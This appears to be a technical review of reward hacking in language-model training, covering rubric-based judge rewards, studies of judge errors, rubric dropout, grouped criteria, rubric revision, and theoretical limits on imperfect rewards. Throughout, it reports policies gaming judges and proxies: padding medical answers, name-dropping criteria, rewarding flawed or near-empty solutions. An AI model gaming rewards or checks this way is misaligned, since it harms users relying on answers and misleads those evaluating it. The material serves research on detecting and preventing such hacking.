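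For each policy, the researchers would measure length, stated confidence, hedging, sycophancy, formatting and refusals in answers to the training prompts. They should settle this list and decide how large a change matters before training, then add any biases that an automated search finds in the corrected reward models. They should measure quality with a method that doesn't share the reward model's criteria, such as questions with known answers or blind human comparisons.

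Varying the strength of each correction would help separate overcorrection from substitution. If a weaker version improves quality, the full version was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the correction is probably removing something useful or strengthening another bias, and the feature measurements would indicate which. The experiment would need more than four seeds. Halving the width of the interval for accuracy at $\lambda=8$ would take about 16, assuming that differences between seeds account for most of the uncertainty.

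## What happens when the rubric itself is the reward

Crome uses rubrics only to write training pairs for a learned reward model, which then does the scoring. Many developers now skip the learned model. During reinforcement learning, a language model called the judge, or verifier, checks each answer against a list of criteria for its prompt, and the weighted share of criteria met is the reward. This suits fields such as medicine, where no program can check an answer. But the policy is then optimised directly against the rubric, so any gap between the criteria and real quality becomes an error in the reward.

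Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Positive weights mark what an answer should contain, and negative weights mark what it should avoid. A common form of the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose somebody reports crushing chest pain, and the rubric has four criteria. Telling the person to call an ambulance has weight 4. Listing possible causes of the pain, suggesting that they note when it began, and recommending a follow-up appointment each have weight 2. An answer that omits the ambulance but meets the other three criteria scores $(2+2+2)/10 = 0.6$. An answer that says to call an ambulance and lists possible causes also scores $(4+2)/10 = 0.6$. Both answers get the same reward, although the first could lead to the person's death.

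Srivastava and colleagues write the true reward as $f(x, C(y))$, where $C(y)$ holds the causal attributes of the answer $y$ and $f$ can be any function. A rubric reward replaces $C(y)$ with a finite list of attributes, which can be incomplete. It relies on a judge to assess those attributes in the answer, and the judge can be wrong. It also assumes that $f$ is a weighted sum, which can be the wrong function.

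### Mistakes by the judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers for evaluation only. The weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains.

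The paper's main measure is the exploitation rate, calculated every 25 steps. It is the share, by weight, of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a total weight of 8, the rate is 40%.

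With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, they showed the same rise as the smaller policy.

The rate can rise even if the policy isn't finding more errors to exploit. Suppose that between two checkpoints early in training, the policy newly meets 10 criteria and is falsely credited with 5 others, for a rate of 33%. If it later meets only 3 new criteria between checkpoints while false credits stay at 5, the rate is 63%. Better evidence of harm comes from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the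 gain (25% according to the paper's text, 19% according to its table). With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

Some of the errors that remain with the strong judge may be correct credits that the panel wrongly rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with expert labels on medical answers, using an average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel's consensus scored 80.5, the strong judge 80.2 and the weak judge 76.3, so the panel was barely closer to the experts than the strong judge was.

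The researchers also had language models sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related concept or a general topic match. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

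*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the judges by editing 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that met the criterion, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the edit instead removed general statements and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting general statements did. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but that would have to be very common to explain the result.

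A developer can limit this damage by stopping training early, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for it that needs no panel. They put the rubric $c$ in the policy's own prompt, sample answers $y$, and compare the average log-probability per token without and with the rubric:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x, c)}{|y|}\right].$$

$\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In each of the four main runs, its correlation with the panel's score was at least 0.91, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show that the panel's score had peaked. But $\Delta$ measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

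### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The panel's three judges compared the model's answers from before and after medical training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the starting model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

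Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward content far more than they penalise faults. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for including something, and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

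Longer answers contained more false claims. Across checkpoints, for the same prompt, the number of presence criteria an answer met correlated at +0.20 with its number of false claims but at −0.01 with the proportion of its claims that were false. The trained model therefore seems to make more mistakes mainly because it makes more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Each setting also had only one training run.

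The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either. They were told to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one, and two of their five dimensions penalise padding. On HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's answers lengthened less, the judges preferred the starting model in 407 of 718 decided cases (57%). The size of the reversal evidently depends heavily on the prompts, and probably on the instructions too.

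### Withholding criteria at random

If the policy exploits particular criteria, one remedy is to make each of them less dependable. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random fraction $f$ of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. With $m_k = 1$ for the criteria kept and 0 for the rest, and with positive weights only, the reward is

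$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

All answers to a prompt share the same $m$ because GRPO compares them. Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge. A policy might learn to open every answer with a bulleted summary because one criterion asks for good organisation. With dropout, the summary earns reward only on the steps that include that criterion.

Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, dropout multiplies an answer's average lead over its group by $1-f$ and adds noise with variance $f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$. Here $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. At $f=0.5$ both keep an average lead of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The extra noise should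 slow the learning of behaviour that depends on one criterion.

However, a heavily weighted correct decision also depends on a single criterion. In the chest pain example, dropping one of the four criteria at random leaves both answers with an average of 4.5 points, so they are still tied. Dropout may reduce overfitting to individual criteria, but an answer can still make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones.

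To measure hacking, the researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, for the gold score. Both judges graded the policy every 20 steps, and the reported scores are for prompts not used in training. In the medical run without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's proxy score climbed to 72%. The table gives gold scores in per cent, and its last three columns are averages over steps 400 to 600.

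| Model | Prompts | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout usually raises the score late in training, especially in science, but barely changes the peak. In every row, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than training longer with dropout, so dropout is mainly useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

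Most entries come from a single run. The exception is the 4B medical model with half the criteria dropped, which Yang and colleagues trained twice. The second run scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout, so the largest medical gain in the table did not replicate. The 8B science gains of 6 to 7 points are more likely to be real because they are about twice the gap between the two medical runs.

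Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, which raises that chance to 50%. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons Yang and colleagues report. But the 2.8-point gain is over the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs on the 4B medical model, and both versions of block dropout score slightly below the stronger run.

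### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the main problem to the weighted sum. Its method, ProRubric, has a language model sort 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups before training, following the stages of a clinical protocol. A group counts only if every criterion in it holds:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_j W_j \prod_{i\in I_j} q_i}{\sum_j W_j},$$

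where $I_j$ is a group, $W_j$ is the sum of its criteria's absolute weights, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that voids the whole group.

Suppose the criteria for calling an ambulance and listing the causes form one group with weight 6, the other two criteria form a second with weight 4, and an answer earns a group's weight only by meeting every criterion in it. The answer that omits the ambulance now scores 0.4, while the answer with the ambulance and the causes still scores 0.6. But an answer that says to call an ambulance and recommends a follow-up appointment completes neither group, so it scores 0 even though it includes the critical decision.

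The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to score it on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage uses detailed criteria for each prompt, much like those used in training. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is stated clearly. All rows for trained models below are averages over three seeds.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
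|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
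| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric plus the criterion on appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the resulting policy wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

Grouping the criteria word for word is the cleanest control because it leaves their text unchanged. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and coverage also rose, so the policy didn't improve simply by learning less. Halving the length limit barely helped, which supports the concern behind reward bias substitution that correcting length alone may not improve the policy. A strong KL penalty with the weighted sum brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4. ProRubric with a milder penalty had about the same appropriateness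 (48.0) and better coverage (30.5).

Two of the controls are less conclusive than they look. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help, but these make up only 13.5% of the list. If all criteria began with equal weights, the critical ones would hold about 38% of the positive weight after tripling, so the others could still outweigh them. Using a single overall score changes more than the aggregation, because a judge that reads the whole list and gives one mark can also take account of faults that no criterion mentions.

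Before training anything, the researchers edited 300 of the starting model's answers and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

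Grouping removes the reward for name-dropping, as intended, but it doesn't increase the penalty for leaving out the critical decision. Even ProRubric lowers the score by only 2.2 points when that decision is missing. The likely reason, which also explains the score of 0 in the chest pain example, is that deleting the most important part of a group changes nothing if the answer already fails that group. So grouping seems to help more by ending the reward for easy additions than by protecting the critical decision.

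The weighted sum lowered scores on a general measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered no more than about 3 points, while ProRubric, which rewrites them, recovered 7.5, so the rewriting mattered there.

The size of the medical loss also depends on the judge. It is 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 8.2 with a judge from the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek's verdicts agree with physicians' labels almost as well as physicians agree with each other (a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), which is some reason to trust the larger figure. ProRubric still scores 17 points below the starting model. When two judges compared the answers without a rubric, one chose the starting model over ProRubric in 33% of decided medical pairs and the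 other in 80%.

### Revising criteria during training

Rubrics can also be too vague. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a heart procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives credit. In their method, MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion, based on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so scores of 0.9, 0 and 0.8 earn nothing.

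A separate small model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response, and its accuracy adds to the reward. Each prompt has a second version in which one relevant fact differs, such as the patient's age, with the rubric adjusted to match.

After each stage of training, MetaRubric gives more weight to the types of criteria that the policy most often fails to meet, within limits that keep optional criteria from outranking essential ones. A language model then proposes clearer wording, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The method accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with reference judgements on held-out answers and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed.

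On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest prompts, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric, and 13.0 with MetaRubric, which revises the rubric. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 13.3 with a fixed rubric. On PubMedQA, a set of 500 biomedical questions with known answers, MetaRubric beat the best fixed-rubric algorithm by 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points for the three models tested. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, and each setting had one seed, so it's unclear whether revising the rubric raises scores more than a better training algorithm would.

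Some evidence suggests that the revisions matter within MetaRubric. Freezing the wording and the weights lowered the result from 13.0 to about 9.9. Training a fresh model on the final rubric gave only 9.0, less than ordinary GRPO achieved with the original rubric. Fan and Yoon infer that the sequence of changes contributes to the method's benefit, which is plausible because the weights follow the policy's current errors. If so, the gain comes from adapting the training signal to the policy, and the final rubric isn't a better description of a good answer.

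Fan and Yoon count 4,727 revised HealthBench criteria, but their published settings allow only one proposed revision per stage and at most about 1,300 training updates in total, so the main runs presumably used different settings.

### Judge, missing criteria or sum

When the judge is weak, its errors are the largest source of failure. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with the weak judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong one. The runs differed only in the judge, so the weak judge's errors account for more than half of the decline in both fields, though these are single runs and results may vary between runs. *Rubric Dropout* adds little here because all its training used GPT-4o-mini, and its gains could come from less exploitation of either the judge or the criteria.

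The rest of the medical decline seems to come about equally from missing criteria and from combining criteria in a weighted sum. In the ProRubric experiments, grouping the existing criteria recovered 8.9 points of appropriateness, and adding one missing criterion to the weighted sum recovered 8.2. ProRubric alone recovered 10.8 points, and ProRubric with the extra criterion recovered 17.1, close to the 19.0 expected if the two gains simply added together. These results support both the claim in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* that aggregation is a separate cause and the view of Mahmoud and colleagues, who blamed incomplete rubrics.

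The estimate for missing criteria is probably too high, because the added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria and carries between a sixth and a third of the total weight. Another 11 points remain unexplained even with both remedies. The judge may again account for some of them, because on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the training judge's family passed the weighted-sum policy's answers and DeepSeek failed them.

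Breaking quality into criteria was still useful, because the list made it possible to locate these errors and coverage improved under every version of the reward. But a judge that read the whole list and gave one score did as well as ProRubric, both here and with an 8-billion-parameter policy (47.6 against 45.8 for appropriateness). In medicine, then, the criteria seem more useful as instructions to a judge than as separate scores to add up.

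### Whether the criteria are causal

None of the four papers tests whether meeting a criterion makes an answer better. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence on criteria as correlational. The ProRubric experiments do intervene by editing answers, but they mostly measure how the edits change the reward. Fan and Yoon's deletion test measures how the judge responds, and their paired prompts show which requirements depend on a fact, but not which ones matter to a patient. Yang and colleagues randomise which criteria count at each step, but the selection changes too often to link a lasting change in quality to any one criterion.

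A direct test would need four versions of the answer to each prompt, one for each combination of the critical decision being present or absent and the easier criteria being met or unmet. Neutral text would keep the lengths similar. Clinicians who hadn't seen the rubric would rate the versions without knowing which was which. A criterion is causal in Srivastava and colleagues' sense if meeting it raises the ratings while everything else stays fixed.

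The same ratings would test whether a weighted sum fits. Suppose the average rating on a seven-point scale is 2.0 with neither the easy criteria nor the decision, 2.2 with only the easy criteria, 5.0 with only the decision and 6.0 with both. The easy criteria then add 1.0 when the decision is present but only 0.2 when it is missing. In a weighted sum, they would add the same amount in both cases. With 400 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.5 between ratings, the standard error of the 0.8 difference would be about 0.15.

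Researchers could test whether causal criteria also remain reliable under optimisation by training one policy on the criteria that raised the ratings and another on an equal number drawn at random from the full rubric. Both sets would have the same total weight and use the same strong judge. The researchers would train both policies with a weighted sum and again with grouping, using several seeds, and have clinicians compare them blind at equal KL divergence. If the policy trained on causal criteria declined as much as the other under the weighted sum but not under grouping, the choice of criteria would matter less than how the reward combines them.

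## What no imperfect reward can guarantee

Even if causal rubrics and information penalties removed every known bias, a reward model would still score some answers slightly wrong. Theoretical results show how a policy could exploit those errors. The results cover policies that nobody has trained, but they rest on assumptions that language models only partly meet.

### When a proxy is unhackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising the proxy reward can never lower the true one. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

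$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic over cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act randomly. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and has a true reward of 1, while one that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time averages 0.9 on the proxy and has an average true reward of 1.9.

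Language models choose their words at random, so the result for random policies applies. Under this result, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. If neither does, one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. We can form a mixture that uses the best policy with probability $p$ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy $\pi$ ties with the mixture at some $p=a$ under the true reward and at some $p=b$ under the proxy. If $a$ and $b$ differed, the mixture with $p$ halfway between them would score higher than $\pi$ under one reward and lower under the other, so the rewards would be hackable. Hence $a=b$ for every policy, and the rankings agree.

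The argument works only if mixtures of policies are also policies. This holds for a language model, whose next word can depend on all the text so far. A longer proof covers smaller sets of policies, such as all those whose proxy reward is close to the best possible.

A proxy reward can rank every answer correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 2. A policy that gives the best or the worst answer with equal probability averages 1.5 under both. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A reward model that used only causal attributes but gave accuracy slightly too little weight would also be hackable, as would one whose bottleneck merged answers of different quality.

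But a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. Let $\pi_\lambda$ be the solution to the KL-penalised objective at strength $\lambda = 1/\beta$, with proxy $\hat r$ and true reward $r^*$. For each prompt, differentiating the average true reward gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(\hat r, r^*).$$

More optimisation therefore helps as long as scores and quality are positively correlated among the answers the current policy produces. A proxy that ranks all answers correctly never has a negative covariance with quality, so optimisation of this kind can't do harm in the three-answer example. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict.

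Skalse and colleagues also prove that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions of that theorem, which fails when the policies differ along only one dimension. For example, if two policies have unequal value, a proxy that distinguishes them ranks them either in the same order as the true reward or in the opposite order. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit either the available policies or the optimisation, and should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

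### Low test error and high regret

Regret is the gap between the best policy's true reward and the trained policy's. It measures how much a policy loses, which unhackability does not. Fluri and colleagues study how a learned reward model can have low error on a test set while the policy trained on it has high regret.

Suppose the reference policy gives good answers (true reward 1) half the time and poor ones (true reward 0) otherwise. One answer in a million is a poor one that contains an odd phrase. The reward model gives such answers a score of 2 and scores all others correctly. Its average error on the reference policy's answers is two millionths of a point, and a test on 10,000 of them has a 99% chance of finding no error. The table shows the policy that solves the KL-penalised objective.

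| $\beta$ | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.997 |
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.001 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05 turns an excellent policy into a useless one. This problem is separate from the audit impossibility theorem. That theorem relies on the two distributions being unrelated, whereas the test answers here come from the reference policy itself.

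A guarantee requires the proxy's error to be small on every answer, not just on average. If the proxy is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward, a policy that maximises the proxy has regret of at most $2\varepsilon$, because the proxy can underrate the best policy by at most $\varepsilon$ and overrate the chosen one by at most $\varepsilon$. No finite test can establish such a bound for all possible texts. Causal rewrites can help by adding answers to the training data that the reference policy rarely writes, but only if they happen to include the ones a policy would exploit.

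*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Rewording or padding a solution changed two such models' scores by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases, so they had little of the style bias that DIR and CausalRM target. Yet policies trained against process reward models on competition mathematics reached rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. One model rewarded elaborate but flawed reasoning, and another rewarded very short text that avoided errors by having almost no content.

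Fixed tests did give some warning in this case, because one of the reward models still gave high scores when the researchers replaced the question with an unrelated one. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could presumably solve few of these problems, so it could gain little except by exploiting the score.

### Heavy and light tails

In the example with the odd phrase, the KL penalty works until the extra point of reward outweighs the rarity of the phrase. How well it works in general depends on how quickly high scores become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential,

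$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad\text{for all } t>0.$$

They prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold $t$ to about $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the average. The cost is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(U>t)}.$$

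This example sets $c=1$ and compares a heavy tail, $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$, with a light one, $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$. The average score rises by 1.3 to 1.5 points for the heavy tail and by 1 point for the light one. The KL divergences, calculated exactly, are as follows.

| Threshold $t$ | New chance of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
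| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get its extra score with almost no KL divergence by giving a vastly overrated answer once in a thousand attempts. Adding a point with the light tail takes at least 0.31 nats, even if the policy shifts probability smoothly towards higher scores, which requires less divergence than any row of the table.

If the extreme scores are errors, this policy is no better than the reference policy, because it behaves almost identically on nearly every attempt. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. Their theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. They think training would more likely increase both reward and KL divergence.

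When the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimising the reward still improves quality. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, which is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, so the policy reaches the same quality as if it had optimised $V$ alone at the same $\beta$. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 4, both Gaussian. Average quality rises by $1/\beta$ with or without the error, but with it, four fifths of the KL divergence comes from the shift towards higher errors. At equal KL divergence, a reward model without the error would give $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, times the improvement.

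Independence is probably the assumption that fails. Kwa and colleagues give a case where quality follows a standard Gaussian and errors occur only when quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but their variance in that range is 4, so almost all the highest scores belong to mediocre answers with large errors. They say that average quality tends to 0 as selection gets stricter, but the limit seems to be 1, since slightly better answers need slightly smaller errors to reach the same score. Either way, average quality stops improving, whereas with independent errors it would rise without limit.

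Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly Gaussian, though its scores on random strings were ambiguous. An adversarial search found a text that scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is fairly reassuring about those two models. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because error and quality are not independent.

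For the defences, where the errors fall therefore matters more than their average size. A method that made a reward model more accurate on ordinary answers, but left large errors on fluent mediocre ones, would improve the model's benchmark score without making it safer to optimise. This also applies to penalties other than KL. IBL, for example, works only if erroneous scores grow more slowly than distance in the latent space.

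### How much information a safe reward needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that knows its environment and fully optimises a fixed proxy $\hat r$. The proxy depends only on outcomes. An average true reward below some threshold $V^\dagger$ counts as catastrophic. This threshold lies above $\bar V$, the best an agent can do by optimising a reward unrelated to the true one, and no higher than what a policy could achieve with no information at all. The theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires

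$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the unrelated reward, and $\mathrm{Bern}(p)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The highest attainability of any outcome is $p_{\text{att}}$.

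They explain the bound with a simplified case, in which $\bar\sigma$ drops out. Each outcome is safe with probability $\bar V$, independently of the others, and the designer can't tell in advance which outcomes will be attainable. They sort the outcomes at random into $1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group, so the top outcome in nearly every group has to be safe. Making one group's top outcome safe with probability $V^\dagger$ instead of $\bar V$ takes at least $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ bits of information about the true reward. The groups are independent, so these requirements add up.

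If one outcome in a thousand is safe, a designer who wants a 90% chance of safety needs 8.5 bits for each group. With an attainability of one in a million, the total is 8.5 million bits. The 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT's reward model could carry at most about 0.6 million bits, since a ranking of nine answers holds at most 18.5. But a reward model also starts from a language model whose training text contains a great deal of information about what people value.

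Marklund and colleagues get far larger totals for a coding agent by multiplying the terabytes needed to describe one outcome by millions or billions of outcomes. This seems too pessimistic, because picking out a safe outcome takes much less information than describing it in full, unless safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

The bound also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. For a chatbot, an outcome is a prompt and its answer, and it is attainable only if somebody sends that prompt. A million equally common prompts would again require 8.5 million bits. A second theorem covers the case where the true reward is constant within known groups of outcomes. If the prompts fell into 1,000 equally common kinds, and the answers to each kind fell into known groups whose members have equal value, the bound would drop to 8,500 bits.

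This is a good argument for causal rubrics. A rubric specifies which answers deserve the same reward, so a correct one reduces how much information the comparisons have to supply. An information bottleneck can't do this, because compressing a representation never adds information about the true reward. The bound is only a minimum, so a reward model that meets it may still be unsafe.

With weaker optimisation, a proxy can carry less information and still be useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any positive number of bits, some proxy carrying at most that much information produces a better policy than an uninformed one when optimised at the right strength. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The covariance formula suggests that this happens because optimising a proxy that correlates even slightly with the true reward among the starting policies increases the true reward at first. The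 theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right strength, and it doesn't apply to every proxy.

### Bounded optimisation and renewed feedback

Given these results, developers can stop early or keep $\beta$ high, using fresh human judgements of the current policy's answers to check that the covariance between score and quality is still positive. In the example with the odd phrase, they would stop near $\beta = 0.15$ and lose almost nothing.

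Designers can also change how they measure departure from known behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes penalising changes in which situations a policy reaches, instead of changes in its choice of actions. This matters most for agents that act over many steps, where a small change in actions can lead to very different situations. Kwa and colleagues point out that heavy-tailed errors also defeat a KL penalty on the situations a policy reaches.

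Collecting new feedback does the most to avoid the theorems' limits, because the theorems assume a fixed reward. At $\beta=0.05$, the odd phrase appears in 99.9% of the policy's answers, so an error that 10,000 test answers would probably have missed shows up in the first few comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give a procedure for this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and learn a correction to add to the original reward. The loss discourages changes where the original reward ranked a pair correctly. Where the original ranking was wrong, the loss favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one.

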